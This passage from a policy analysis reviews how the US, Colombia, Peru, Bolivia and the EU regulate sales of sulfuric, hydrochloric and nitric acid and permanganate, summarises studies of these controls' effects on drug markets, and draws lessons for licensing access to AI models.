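In the same rulemaking, DEA chose the threshold for iodine differently. It contacted more than 300 veterinary suppliers and farm stores to find out what ordinary walk-in customers bought, and learned that ranchers and farriers bought at most three two-ounce bottles at a time. It then set the threshold at 0.4 kilograms, about twice that amount. This is a sensible method, but it requires a group of lawful small buyers with similar habits. The threshold no longer applies, because iodine is now on List I without one, and sellers have to record even a single bottle of the crystals.

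### Five orders

The table applies the rules to five invented orders.

| Order | Regulated? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two shipments of hydrochloric acid, 30 gallons each, to one buyer in Colombia in the same month | The second one is | The month's total reaches 60 gallons, above the 50-gallon threshold |
| 5,000 gallons of sulfuric acid to a mill in Texas | No | Domestic sales of the liquid acids are excluded |
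| 5,000 gallons of sulfuric acid to a factory in Germany | No | Germany is not one of the 14 destinations |
| One small cylinder of hydrogen chloride gas to a buyer in Ohio | Yes | The domestic threshold for the gas is zero |
| A tank truck holding 20,000 pounds of the gas, to a plant in Ohio | No | A single container of 12,000 pounds or more is exempt |

Exporting to the Colombian buyer requires the most paperwork. The exporter can send the first 30 gallons without a declaration. For the second 30, which bring the total to about a quarter of a tonne of acid, the exporter has to check the buyer, obtain a copy of its Colombian permit and notify DEA 15 days ahead, or three business days ahead if the buyer already counts as a regular customer.

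The Texas mill is buying about 35 tonnes and does not have to show any identification under these rules. But the 1996 law created a civil penalty for supplying laboratory goods, with reckless disregard, to someone who uses them to make drugs, and DEA pointed out that the definition of such goods includes every listed chemical. Sellers therefore decide for themselves what checks are sensible, and the government can penalize them afterwards for ignoring an obvious danger. For AI, this kind of liability would be an alternative to licensing ordinary customers, and it would burden honest ones very little. But it would apply only after the harm, and only if investigators could trace the product back to the sale.

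An exporter filling a German order of the same size files no declaration with DEA. It is still illegal for anyone to export a listed chemical while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that it will be used to make illegal drugs, and this ban covers any quantity and any country. Cocaine laboratories now operate in western Europe too, so the list of 14 destinations fits the drug trade less well than it did in 1992. The practical effect is probably small, because a laboratory in Europe would have little reason to import its acid from the United States.

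The seller of the cylinder of gas must identify the buyer, with the stricter proof if the buyer pays cash, and keep a record. The seller must notify DEA in advance only if something about the order is suspicious. None of these requirements apply to the tank truck on the last line, although it holds hundreds or thousands of times as much gas. If the same plant ordered its 20,000 pounds in cylinders, the rule would cover every cylinder.

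## What studies of drug markets found after chemicals were controlled

If the 1992 rule on American acid exports made cocaine harder to produce, the price or purity of cocaine sold in the United States should have changed. Most research on such effects comes from a team led by James Cunningham, a social epidemiologist at the University of Arizona. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews the team's twelve studies, which cover 26 regulatory actions in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

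In theory, drug makers who lose access to a chemical have to find another source or method, or stop. Finding one takes time, so production drops for a while, prices rise and people use less. Cunningham told the trade magazine R&D World that cocaine and methamphetamine producers who supply international markets need huge amounts of lawfully made chemicals, so cutting off access should reduce the supply.

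### Four rules on cocaine chemicals

Only one of the twelve studies covers the 1992 acid rule. Cunningham, Russell Callaghan and Lon-Mu Liu published it in 2015. They used monthly figures for the mainland United States, from January 1987 to April 2011, from a government database of drug evidence. They tracked the price per gram of pure cocaine, the purity of the cocaine, and the amount of pure cocaine in seizures under six kilograms.

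The researchers use an interrupted time series design. They fit a statistical model that allows for trends, seasons and the tendency of one month to resemble the last, then test whether the level shifts when a rule takes effect. They also check drugs that the rule should not affect. In 1989, the levels for heroin and methamphetamine shifted along with cocaine's, but marijuana's did not. This makes sense because the 1989 law also covered chemicals used to make heroin and methamphetamine.

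| Rule | Price | Purity | Amount in seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989: potassium permanganate and several solvents | Up 36% | Down 4% | Down 28% |
| 1992: sulfuric and hydrochloric acid | No significant change | No significant change | Down 29% |
| 1995: methyl isobutyl ketone, a solvent | Up 25% | No significant change | No significant change |
| 2006: sodium permanganate | Up 100% | Down 35% | Down 22% |

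The market recovered from the 1989 rule within one to two years. It had hardly recovered from the 2006 rule by April 2011, when the data end.

The doubling in the price per pure gram after 2006 partly reflects weaker cocaine. If purity falls by 35 per cent and dealers charge the same for a bag, the price per pure gram rises by about 54 per cent. Buyers therefore still faced a large change, paying perhaps 30 per cent more for the same weight with a third less cocaine in it.

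The acid rule looks much weaker. Dealers short of cocaine would normally raise the price or dilute the product, and they seem to have done neither. The drop in seizures is the only sign of an effect. With three measures each tested at the 5 per cent level, at least one would show a statistically significant change by chance about 14 per cent of the time, even if the rule did nothing. This assumes the measures are independent, which they probably aren't quite.

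The 2006 turning point appears in other records too. Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan (2016), in *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption*, used a national survey of about 723,000 people covering 2002 to 2014. The number of people who had used cocaine in the past year fell by about 1.9 million, or 32 per cent, and had not recovered by the end of 2014. Delcher and colleagues (2017), in *Supply-Side Disruption in Cocaine Production Associated With Cocaine-Related Maternal and Child Health*, found 221 fewer cocaine-related hospital stays a month among pregnant women and 128 fewer among newborns. So errors in the drug-evidence database cannot explain the 2006 result. But all of these studies rely on the same date, and anything else that cut the cocaine supply around the end of 2006 would produce the same pattern.

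### Why permanganate may matter more than acid

The most likely reason for the difference is that drug makers can replace acid suppliers more easily than permanganate suppliers. Sodium permanganate is a direct substitute for potassium permanganate, which American law had controlled since 1989. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), point out that American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s, just before the rule. The 2006 rule may therefore have removed the replacement that some cocaine producers depended on, which would also help explain why the market did not recover as it had after 1989.

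The acids, by contrast, have sellers all over the world. Even if every American exporter complied with the 1992 rule, foreign customers could buy from a seller in another country.

The rules also differed in scope, which makes them harder to compare. The 1989 and 2006 rules covered sales within the United States as well as exports. The 1992 and 1995 rules, which had the weakest results, covered only trade with parts of the Americas. A wider acid rule might have done better, but I put little weight on this because most cocaine laboratories were in South America, which the acid rule covered.

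The results give some support to reserving strict AI controls for capabilities that are hard to get elsewhere, as the UN commission did with chemicals when it moved permanganate to Table I. But the evidence is thin, since it covers only four rules on one drug, and the cocaine result that supports this approach most strongly is the one critics have questioned most.

### Why seizures are hard to interpret

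The case that the acid rule worked depends on seizure data, but police can seize less cocaine because less is available, because they are doing less, or because dealers have started carrying smaller amounts.

Analysts have also interpreted rising seizures in opposite ways. The US Justice Department, in *Drug Availability in the United States*, took rising methamphetamine seizures in 2008 and 2009 as a sign that the drug had become easier to get. Falling prices and rising purity at the time gave that interpretation some support. Giommoni attributes a 60 per cent rise in Colombian cocaine seizures between 2006 and 2009 to tougher enforcement, which would leave less cocaine to export. Changes in price and purity usually show which interpretation is right, but neither changed after the acid rule.

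Seizures of laboratories have a similar problem. Mississippi required a prescription for some cold medicines in 2010 because small methamphetamine producers were using them. Police then found between 50 and 77 per cent fewer laboratories, depending on the study, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. The rule probably closed small laboratories, but users seem to have kept buying methamphetamine from other sources.

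### Canada's rule on acids and solvents

Only one other rule in this research covers the acids. In January 2004 Canada restricted sales of six essential chemicals to registered dealers and required permits for exports to certain destinations. The six were sulfuric acid, hydrochloric acid and the solvents acetone, toluene, ethyl ether and methyl ethyl ketone. The Government of Canada's *Precursor Control Legislation* describes the national system of licensing and registration that this rule completed. Two rules in 2003 had already covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, cold-medicine ingredients used to make methamphetamine.

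*Impact of US and Canadian precursor regulation on methamphetamine purity* (Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan, 2009) examined purity in the United States. *Impact of Canadian federal methamphetamine precursor and essential chemical regulations* (Callaghan, Cunningham and colleagues, 2009) examined methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in Canada.

| Canadian rule | Methamphetamine purity in the US | Hospital admissions in Canada |
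|---|---|---|
| January 2003: imports and exports of precursors | Up 15.7 points | No change |
| July 2003: domestic sales of precursors | Up 13.7 points | Up 20% |
| January 2004: acids and solvents | Down 13.9 points | Up 21% |

These results are hard to reconcile. If the 2004 rule made methamphetamine scarcer or weaker, Canadian hospitals should have seen fewer patients. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that organised crime groups, which could evade the controls more easily and supply more of the drug, were replacing small producers at about the time of the rules. Cunningham's team suggests that American purity rose in 2003 because the rules mainly hurt producers of low-quality methamphetamine, which left the purer product on the market.

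Both explanations are possible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results. The data end in the spring of 2005, little more than a year after the last rule. The three rules also came within twelve months, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

The acids' separate effect is impossible to isolate because the 2004 rule covered them together with four solvents. If the rule did lower purity in the United States, I suspect the solvents contributed more. American drug law did not control domestic sales of liquid acid, so an American producer had no particular need for Canadian acid.

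### Giommoni's criticisms

Giommoni objects mainly to the timing. Cocaine takes roughly 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, but Cunningham's team tested for a change at the moment each rule took effect. The team argues that drug makers kept no stockpiles of the chemicals, which would explain a quick effect on laboratories but not why a dealer in New York would change prices or purity straight away.

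The acid rule does badly on this test. Cocaine on sale in October 1992 would have come from leaf grown between about October 1990 and April 1991, at least eight months before DEA proposed the rule. Prices can react early, since a trafficker who expects a shortage may hold stock back, but they did not move after the acid rule.

Giommoni also argues that the team dismissed other causes too quickly. Juan Manuel Santos became Colombia's defence minister in July 2006, five months before the sodium permanganate rule. He shifted the government's effort from destroying coca fields towards seizing cocaine and closing laboratories, and the number of laboratories closed rose by 26 per cent by 2009. This shift could explain much of the change in American cocaine prices, even without a permanganate shortage.

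One proposed test is to check whether cocaine prices also jumped in other countries that import it from South America, as they should have if the permanganate rule caused a real shortage. This could rule out a purely American cause, but it couldn't show which of the two South American explanations is right, because Santos's campaign would also have reduced supply to those countries. Interviews with people who ran laboratories at the time might be more informative.

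Giommoni also criticizes the team's choice of dates. Two of their studies of Mexico's controls used November 2005, when the government began cutting pseudoephedrine imports. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, also tested January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten control. That date coincides with a sharp shift in their data. Giommoni says he has no evidence of deliberate manipulation, but he asks for an explanation and wants future researchers to register their methods and dates in advance.

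His last concern is that similar rules had uneven effects, as in Canada. I found no published reply from Cunningham's team to any of these points.

Giommoni finds the results for American methamphetamine rules in the 1990s convincing, partly because other researchers reached similar ones. He has doubts about the results for the Canadian and Mexican rules and for cocaine and heroin, though he does not conclude that the research is wrong. Both of the rules that cover the acids are among those he has doubts about. Caulkins (2015), in *Commentary on Cunningham et al. (2015)*, supported the cocaine study but wanted similar research to verify it.

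### The 2025 review

In 2025, Giommoni and two colleagues published the broadest review of the evidence so far. They searched 13 databases, screened more than 11,000 results and kept 26 studies, 20 of them about the United States and 23 about methamphetamine. They judged 14 of the 37 interventions in these studies effective and 23 ineffective. They did not average the results because the rules, places and measures varied too much. In seven studies, they saw a high risk that an unrelated event had affected the outcome.

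Five of the ten rules on wholesale trade were effective, compared with seven of the 25 on retail sales. Police closed two companies that had been diverting chemicals, one in the United States in 1995 and one in Mexico in 2007. Both closures had large effects, and after the Mexican one the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45 per cent.

The closures suggest that a government may gain more by finding a dishonest seller than by asking every honest one to fill in forms about its customers. The same could apply to AI, though a secretly dishonest seller is less likely there because the companies that sell access to the strongest models are few and well known.

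Ineffective rules tended to share one of three features:

- **They covered chemicals that drug makers were not using.** In 2005 the United States controlled mixtures containing acetic anhydride, and nothing happened to the price, purity or seizures of heroin. The 1989 law had covered the pure chemical, and heroin prices then rose by 93 per cent. The 2005 rule may still have been worthwhile if it stopped heroin producers from turning to mixtures later.
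- **They hit only small producers.** Limits on cold medicine in American pharmacies reduced the number of small laboratories, but large producers did not buy their ingredients there.
- **Suppliers found other sources or routes.** Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose study is in the review, estimated that state limits on cold medicine more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Imports from Mexico then grew and cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the effect on price.

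The review's discussion mentions the acid rule alongside the rules on unused chemicals, which seems wrong to me because cocaine producers do use acid. The third feature fits the acid rule better, since acid was available from many other sellers.

The third feature is also the most worrying for AI licensing, given open-weight models and providers in other countries. The methamphetamine estimates suggest that a control can heavily burden the people it reaches and still have little effect on the market.

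### How long the effects lasted

The effects of even successful controls usually wore off. Methamphetamine markets mostly recovered within two years, while the effects on heroin lasted two to five years and those of the 2006 cocaine rule at least seven. The reviewers attribute the difference to methamphetamine producers' ability to change methods or move, since cocaine and heroin producers are less flexible. The 2023 methamphetamine samples in DEA's *CY 2023 Methamphetamine Annual Report* (2025) averaged 95.5 per cent purity, so the earlier falls in purity did not last.

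In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Scott Cunningham (2024) think the controls were probably worthwhile at first. Producers then adapted, but people buying cold medicine still had to follow the rules. A customer check for AI could easily outlast its benefits in the same way unless somebody reviews it after a few years and is willing to drop it.

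In a survey of work by the drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter, Aziani (2026) reports Reuter's finding that lighter enforcement can achieve many of the intended benefits of prohibition, and that aggressive enforcement often adds harm without reducing drug use much.

### How little of the evidence is about acids

Of the 37 interventions in the 2025 review, two cover sulfuric and hydrochloric acid, and the reviewers count neither as effective. Only the American rule of 1992 covers the acids alone, and only one study has tested it. None of the studies covers nitric acid. The review looked only at drugs, so it provides no evidence on whether acid controls prevent bombings. The most recent rule in the review dates from 2010.

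The studies also evaluate each rule as a whole. A typical rule combines record-keeping, identity checks, reports of suspicious orders and powers to stop a shipment, and nobody has measured which of these matters. The reviewers add that none of the studies looks closely at how strictly governments enforced the rules. An AI regulator who wanted to adopt only the identity check, for example, would have no evidence from these studies on whether it works without the rest.

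## Licensing of acid buyers in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia

Nearly all the world's coca grows in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, and these countries control domestic sales of acids as well as imports and exports. A Colombian factory needs the government's permission before it first buys hydrochloric acid. American and European drug law has no similar requirement for domestic buyers, so the three Andean countries are the closest precedent for licensing the users of an ordinary product. All three have joined the 1988 UN convention, and they share a standard on drug chemicals that their regional bloc, the Andean Community, adopted in 2004.

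### Colombia's certificate

A 1986 drug law created Colombia's permit, the "certificate of absence of reports for drug trafficking". On its face, it states only that no Colombian or foreign authority has reported the holder for trafficking or a related crime. In practice it is a licence, which the Justice Ministry issues for named chemicals at a named site, up to a maximum quantity, after the police inspect the site.

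The Ministerio de Justicia's slides, *Gestión electrónica de los procesos de fiscalización de sustancias químicas controladas* (2023), list storing, buying, using, distributing, importing and producing as the activities that need a certificate. Both individuals and companies need one, but public bodies are exempt. A private university's chemistry department therefore presumably needs a certificate and a public university's does not, though a thief could take acid from either.

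A resolution of January 2015 covers 33 chemicals and products, and nitric acid is not among them. ARL SURA's *Claves sobre la "Resolución 0001 del 08 de enero de 2015"*, an insurer's summary for its clients, shows how the government sorted them:

| Treatment from 2015 | Goods |
|---|---|
| Certificate | 29 goods, including sulfuric acid, hydrochloric acid, potassium permanganate, acetone and paint thinner |
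| Registration only | Cement, petrol, diesel and caustic soda |
| No longer controlled, but still monitored | Urea, lime, kerosene, baking soda, activated carbon, potassium hydroxide and isobutanol |

Colombia's government put cement, fuel and caustic soda in the lighter group because so many people use them. It also limited the controls on cement and fuel to the ten departments (of 32) with the worst illicit crop problems. Colombia produces more cocaine than any other country, yet its government did not think it worthwhile to license everyone who buys cement. A general-purpose AI assistant is more like cement than acid in this respect, because a large share of the public uses it.

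Colombia has lowered the quantity at which its acid rules begin. A 1987 resolution (republished in United Nations, 2003) set limits of five litres a month for liquids and five kilograms for solids, and the rules seem not to have applied to smaller buyers. In 2015 the government gave people who used less than these amounts of sulfuric acid, hydrochloric acid or permanganate three months to obtain a certificate. The acids therefore no longer appear to have a lower limit, and a workshop that uses a litre a month would need the same permit as a refinery. The American threshold for exporting acid to Colombia, 50 gallons a month, is about 38 times the old Colombian limit.

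Colombia's health ministry runs a separate register of retail sales, set up in response to acid attacks on people. *Resolución 2715 de 2014* (Minsalud, 2014) selects substances by how badly they corrode skin and whether attackers had used them in Colombia. This register does include nitric acid, and it covers sulfuric acid from a concentration of 15 per cent. A shop that sells sulfuric acid may therefore have to consider quantity to prevent one harm and concentration to prevent another.

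### What an applicant has to show

*Decreto 585 de 2018* (Función Pública, 2018) sets out the procedure for obtaining a certificate. A company applies through SICOQ, the ministry's web system for controlled chemicals, pays a fee and then has a month to file its documents. If it misses the deadline, the system cancels the application. Since a Ministerio de Justicia (2021) circular, companies have filed the documents online too.

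The company must identify its legal representatives, its directors and anyone who owns at least 20 per cent of it. It must also send photographs of the storage and production areas, the offices and the front of the building, and obtain a favourable report from a police visit.

First-time applicants must explain why they need the chemical. A company that uses acid describes each stage of its production process, including how long a run takes, how many runs it does a month and how much acid each run uses. A distributor files a market study that names its suppliers, competitors and likely customers and gives the amount it expects to deliver to each customer.

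The ministry uses this to set a quota, the maximum amount the company may handle in a month, six months or a year. Every site has its own quota for each chemical. A company that exceeds its quota without a good excuse must apply for permission to destroy the excess at its own expense.

In Colombia, an official uses a description of the buyer's process to set a quota, so sellers don't have to judge for themselves whether an order is abnormally large, as European and American sellers do. This is possible because a factory's need for acid depends on what it makes. Someone who knows how much steel a plant cleans, for example, can estimate its acid consumption fairly well. A software company could not estimate its use of an AI model as reliably, and any estimate would probably be out of date within months.

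The background check is weaker evidence because it identifies only people whom some authority has already reported. Officials have to rely on the police visit and the production figures to catch everyone else. An AI company could not run even this check on its own, because police forces hold the reports, but a government could run it and tell the company whether the applicant passed.

An applicant whom the ministry turns down, or a company whose certificate it cancels, can ask the same office to reconsider but has no appeal to a higher one. However, a company that fails to get a temporary authorisation, which lasts at most 90 days, can appeal.

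### A record of every movement

Until 2015, companies kept their records in a bound ledger with numbered pages and no crossings-out. They now enter them in SICOQ. Ministerio de Justicia's *Guía de registros de movimientos en SICOQ* (2021), the user manual, describes 20 kinds of entry, from purchases and sales to losses by evaporation or accident. Companies must log each movement on the day it happens, even on a Sunday, and log a shipment before it leaves.

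In the manual's example, a company that dilutes 100 kilograms of acid to a strength of 10 per cent enters the consumption of 100 kilograms and then the preparation of 1,000 kilograms, because the whole solution counts as controlled acid. If someone buys 100 kilograms but types 10, and the system no longer allows them to cancel the entry, they have to subtract 10 and add 100, with a written explanation.

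The seller and the buyer both log every sale and name each other in their entries, so the ministry can compare the two. The ministry also tells sellers to check the security features printed on a buyer's certificate and to contact the holder to confirm the order. Sellers should keep a list of the people at each customer who are allowed to buy.

Officials then look for unusual trends in the records, compare them with import and export data, and carry out audits with the anti-narcotics police. They also consider a company's records when it applies to renew its certificate. This lets officials notice when a company changes after passing the first check, which the American system of notices mostly does not.

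A company that runs an AI model for customers already has a log of what each one asked, so the customers would not need to keep their own. Deciding who should look at the log is harder, because it can include trade secrets and private conversations, while Colombian officials see weights, dates and company names.

### What the system costs lawful users

The fee for a certificate is small. Alianza Team's *Solicitud de renovación/sustitución certificados de carencia de informes por tráfico de estupefacientes* (2022), a guide by a Colombian maker of edible fats, lists the fee as 445,308 pesos, or roughly US$100. A certificate can last up to five years.

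The delay is a bigger burden, because the ministry has up to 60 working days, or about three months, to decide from when the application is complete. A company waiting for a renewal can get a temporary authorisation, which should take no more than 15 working days. But a new company has to wait for the full process, and an existing one cannot use a new site or a larger quota until the ministry approves it.

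The Colombian competition authority reviewed a draft of the 2018 decree and asked the ministry to reconsider whether each requirement was necessary. It also wanted protection for the information that first-time applicants submit, which can include product formulas and customer lists. The ministry added a confidentiality clause but kept the requirements, which it considered reasonable and proportionate.

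The authority also asked why petrol stations did not have to meet the technical requirements. Stations in the affected areas need a certificate, but it covers only the background check and sets no quota. The ministry replied that it had copied this exemption from the 2015 resolution, but gave no reason for exempting petrol stations when other companies have to photograph their storerooms.

Each imported shipment needs a further approval, and importers have to state the exact quantity in the unit on their certificate, according to the Ministerio de Justicia's *Guía de Requerimientos Minjusticia Importaciones*. The ministry is supposed to answer within one or two working days, but on 27 February 2026 the foreign-trade association Analdex (2026) complained that answers were taking more than a month. The delays had begun in December 2025, and a staff shortage made them worse in January. The ministry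 hired more people in February, but the backlog remained.

Analdex described rising storage costs, containers stuck in port and a danger that factories would run out of materials. Its examples were solvents and alcohols, and it did not mention the acids. Still, the episode shows that a licensing system can fail honest users without any change in the rules, when there are too few officials to meet the legal time limit. An AI licence would probably attract many more applicants, and three months is long enough for a newer model to replace the one a customer applied to use.

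### Peru and Bolivia

Under a 2012 legislative decree, Peru's tax and customs agency, SUNAT, licenses acid buyers. Businesses that make, trade, transport or use controlled goods, including both acids, must be on its register. SUNAT is a sensible choice because it already has invoices and customs declarations, so it can compare what a company reports about its acid with the purchases and sales in the company's tax records.

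Peru's controls also depend on location more than Colombia's do. Stricter rules apply in special zones, chiefly around the coca-growing valleys, and trucks carrying controlled goods must keep to official routes. Inspectors therefore have grounds to stop an acid tanker that is off these routes without knowing why the buyer wants the acid.

In Bolivia, a directorate in the Ministry of Government registers companies, and a specialised police force investigates diversion. Registered companies also need approval for particular purchases and separate paperwork for transport. Officials can examine each purchase more closely than under Colombia's quotas, but they have more decisions to make and buyers wait longer. For a service that customers use all day, such as an AI model, only the quota seems workable.

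### Seizures

Acid still reaches cocaine laboratories in all three countries. The International Narcotics Control Board reports that South American countries have long controlled many of the chemicals involved, and that drug makers commonly get them from domestic trade. Licensing has therefore not stopped drug makers from getting these chemicals through the lawful market.

The INCB also describes sources of chemicals that licensing lawful buyers cannot control. Peru reported illegal production of hydrochloric acid in 2023, and the Board says sulfuric acid can be made illegally too, though nobody knows how common this is. Drug makers also replace some controlled chemicals with others, recycle solvents so they need less new supply, and smuggle some chemicals through Ecuador.

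Seizure figures for the acids would not settle how well the controls work. The International Narcotics Control Board publishes seizures of all the convention's chemicals by country, in annexes to reports such as *Precursors and Chemicals Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture of Narcotic Drugs* (2019), which covers 2013 to 2017. The text of its 2025 report gives no totals for the acids and says only that countries where cocaine processing takes place reported "notable seizures" of one or more of four chemicals, including the two acids. The Board adds that some seizures of common chemicals are for breaches of the regulations rather than for drug making, so acid in the statistics might have come from a factory with a lapsed certificate rather than a drug laboratory.

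The evidence on potassium permanganate is better. In the year to November 2024, Colombia, Peru and Bolivia together imported less than 1 per cent of the roughly 33,000 tonnes traded worldwide, or at most about 330 tonnes. Colombia alone seized more than 139 tonnes in 2023, in 281 incidents. That is at least 40 per cent of a year's lawful imports for all three countries, so much of the illegal supply probably never passed through a licensed importer. Bolivia and Peru seized about four tonnes each, far more than in earlier years.

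American chemists also test seized cocaine for signs that its makers used too little permanganate. Less than 1 per cent of the samples from 2023 showed such signs, which suggests that strict controls had not left cocaine producers short. This measure doesn't depend on how hard the police were looking. Permanganate should be easier to control than acid because it has far fewer lawful users.

### Cocaine output

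The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates each year how much cocaine Colombia could produce.

| Year | Land under coca (hectares) | Potential cocaine output (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 169,000 | 1,120 |
| 2019 | 154,000 | 1,137 |
| 2020 | 143,000 | 1,228 |
| 2021 | 204,000 | 1,400 |
| 2022 | 230,000 | 1,738 |
| 2023 | 253,000 | 2,664 |

Output more than doubled while the certificate system was in full operation, but these figures can't show that the system is useless. Farmers planted 50 per cent more coca, and acid permits don't affect how much they plant. Without the controls, output might have grown faster or cocaine might have been cheaper to make.

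The estimates are also a poor way to detect a shortage of chemicals. UNODC calculates potential output from the area planted with coca, the harvest per hectare and the amount of cocaine that laboratories typically get from the leaf. If laboratories ran short of acid for a few months, the estimates would hardly change, because researchers do not measure laboratory efficiency everywhere every year.

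The rest of the increase came from output per hectare, which rose by nearly 60 per cent between 2018 and 2023 because fields became more productive and processing probably improved. Laboratories would be unlikely to improve their processing if they struggled to get chemicals. The controls may still hinder drug makers somewhat, but these figures are evidence against any claim that they seriously restrict production.

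A more direct test would be to compare the prices that drug laboratories and steelworks pay for acid. If licensing works at all, drug makers should pay much more, because someone has to take the risk of diverting, smuggling or making the acid. Similarly, if a company restricts an AI model to licensed customers, the price of an illegal account would give some idea of how much the restriction hinders the people it is meant to stop.

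## Nitric and sulfuric acid under explosives law

Someone making a bomb at home needs far less of any chemical than a cocaine laboratory does, so a rule that exempted small orders would miss the people it was meant to stop. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, restricts sales of nitric and sulfuric acid according to the strength of the acid and the kind of buyer, regardless of quantity.

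### Strength and kind of buyer

The regulation defines a member of the general public as anyone, including an organisation, who buys for a purpose unconnected with a trade, business or profession. A professional user has a "demonstrable need" for the chemical at work and does not pass it on to others. Firms that supply the chemical to others count as economic operators and have the duties of a seller.

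| Strength of the acid | Member of the public | Professional user |
|---|---|---|
| Nitric up to 3%, sulfuric up to 15% | Can buy freely | Can buy freely |
| Nitric above 3% and up to 10%, sulfuric above 15% and up to 40% | Needs a licence, if the country offers one | Can buy after the seller checks identity, trade and intended use |
| Nitric above 10%, sulfuric above 40% | Cannot buy | Same check, with no upper limit |

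The two acids are among nine chemicals in the regulation's Annex I, which are "restricted" above their limits. Annex II lists nine more that anyone can buy at any strength, including acetone, which drug law also covers. Sellers must report suspicious orders and significant thefts of these chemicals to the authorities. The same duty applies to the acids below their limits, so a shop has to report a suspicious order for 2 per cent nitric acid even though anyone can buy it.

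A chemical can move from one list to the other. Sulfuric acid was only reportable under the EU's first law on explosives precursors, passed in 2013, but the current regulation moved it to the restricted list, EUbusiness reported when the new rules took effect.

The EU set the upper limits because, according to the preamble, the risk above them outweighs the "negligible legitimate use" by the public, who can do the same jobs with weaker products or alternatives. That reasoning works for strong nitric acid, which few people use at home. Not many AI capabilities separate professionals from the public so clearly, since students and hobbyists write much the same kinds of program as paid developers.

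Concentration is still the closest equivalent in these acid rules to an AI threshold based on what a model can do, because it is a property of the product itself, while the American 50-gallon threshold concerns only the size of the order. But a chemical supplier can measure an acid's strength cheaply and print it on the label, while two competent teams testing the same AI model may disagree about what it can do.

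The acid limits seem to be the ones the EU adopted in 2019. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023) reports that officials had considered adding some new substances but that the Commission had not changed either annex by the end of October 2023. It does not appear to have done so since. A national government that is worried about an unlisted chemical, or thinks a limit is too high, can impose its own restriction at once. The Commission then has 60 days in which it can order the government to withdraw it. This is much faster than the usual procedure, and an AI regulator might want a similar power for a capability that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

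### A private buyer

Suppose a retired mechanic wants acid for the batteries of the old motorcycles he restores. Battery acid is usually a little over a third sulfuric acid, which puts it above the limit for sale without a license but within the range that a government may license.

Whether the mechanic can buy the acid depends on where he lives. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the measures in the 27 member states and Norway. Seventeen of these 28 countries, including France, Italy and Poland, have a ban. Eight have some form of licensing, though not always for every chemical. Portugal, for example, licenses one substance and Sweden four. For Austria, Germany and Spain, the Commission names the national law but not the approach it takes. In a country with a ban, the mechanic cannot legally buy, keep or use the acid.

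If his country does license sulfuric acid, the authority must consider four things:

- whether he needs the acid and has a legitimate use for it
- whether a weaker acid or a different product would do
- his background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU
- how he plans to store it

Other member states have 10 working days to answer questions about an applicant's criminal record. The authority must refuse the licence if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's purpose, and the applicant can appeal. A licence lasts at most three years, and the fee cannot exceed the cost of processing the application.

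Asking whether a weaker product would be enough could be useful in licensing access to AI. Many people who ask for the most capable model could probably do their work with an ordinary one, and an official could refuse them without deciding whether they are dangerous.

Each time the mechanic buys acid, the shop must check his identity and his licence and write the amount on the licence. A second shop can then see what he bought from the first. The American monthly threshold doesn't track purchases across shops, because each seller adds up only its own sales. AI companies have no shared record either, so a customer whom one company has restricted can look like a new customer to the next.

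### A small business

A jeweller who tests gold with concentrated nitric acid does not need a licence. When she places her first order, the seller must ask for proof of her identity, her trade, the company's name and address, any tax or registration number it has, and her intended use of the acid. The seller can look up a tax number on a European Commission website, which for some countries also shows the registered name and address.

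The seller must then judge whether the buyer's intended use fits their trade. This is a better check than whether the business exists, which is about all that American drug rules require domestic sellers to verify, and it is easier than judging whether the quantity is normal. A jeweller who wants acid to test gold passes easily. A seller with reasonable doubts may refuse the sale and must report the attempt.

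The seller keeps the information for 18 months in case inspectors or police ask for it. For a year after the check, the jeweller can reorder without another one, unless an order differs significantly from her earlier ones. This seems a sensible compromise for AI business accounts too, since it focuses checks on new customers and sudden changes.

The check is deliberately light. According to a Council of the EU note on the negotiations, the compromise text aimed to reduce sellers' paperwork while still letting them detect suspicious use. It also added the model form for end-use declarations.

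Somewhat oddly, an official checks the mechanic's criminal record before he can buy battery acid, but no official checks the jeweller, who is buying something much stronger, unless the seller reports her. The EU accepts this because many small firms could not work without these chemicals, and licensing each one would cost a lot.

The controls are weakest for small businesses, which buy acid at the same strengths as an attacker would and in similar amounts. A workshop with one employee has no storage tanks, rail siding or long history with its supplier to show that it is genuine. The legal definition of a professional has to include such businesses, and it even covers part-time farming on any area of land. With the smallest firms, the seller therefore has to rely on whether the buyer's explanation makes sense. An AI company that offers stronger tools only to professionals would have the same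 trouble with freelancers, because someone who tests software security alone from home may need the same help that a criminal wants.

### Suspicious orders and online marketplaces

A seller must report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, even if the sale did not go through. Four of the regulation's five warning signs concern the customer, who may be unclear about the intended use, be unable to explain it plausibly, refuse to prove their identity, or insist on an unusual method of payment. The fifth is an order in quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use.

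Each country must have a contact point that takes reports at any hour. Sellers must be able to show inspectors that their sales staff know which products contain the listed chemicals. A cashier who doesn't know that a product contains a listed acid has no reason to ask about it.

The law requires sellers to report suspicious orders, but not to refuse every one. Professional users and private licence holders must also report a significant theft within 24 hours of discovering it. American drug rules place no similar duty on customers after an ordinary sale.

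Behaviour is harder to judge online, where the seller may see only a name, an address and a payment. The regulation therefore gives separate duties to online marketplaces, which are sites where other firms sell to customers. The definition also includes a firm's own website if it runs on the marketplace's computing services. A marketplace must tell its sellers what the law requires and help them carry out the checks. It must also have its own procedures for spotting suspicious transactions, and report them within the same 24-hour limit.

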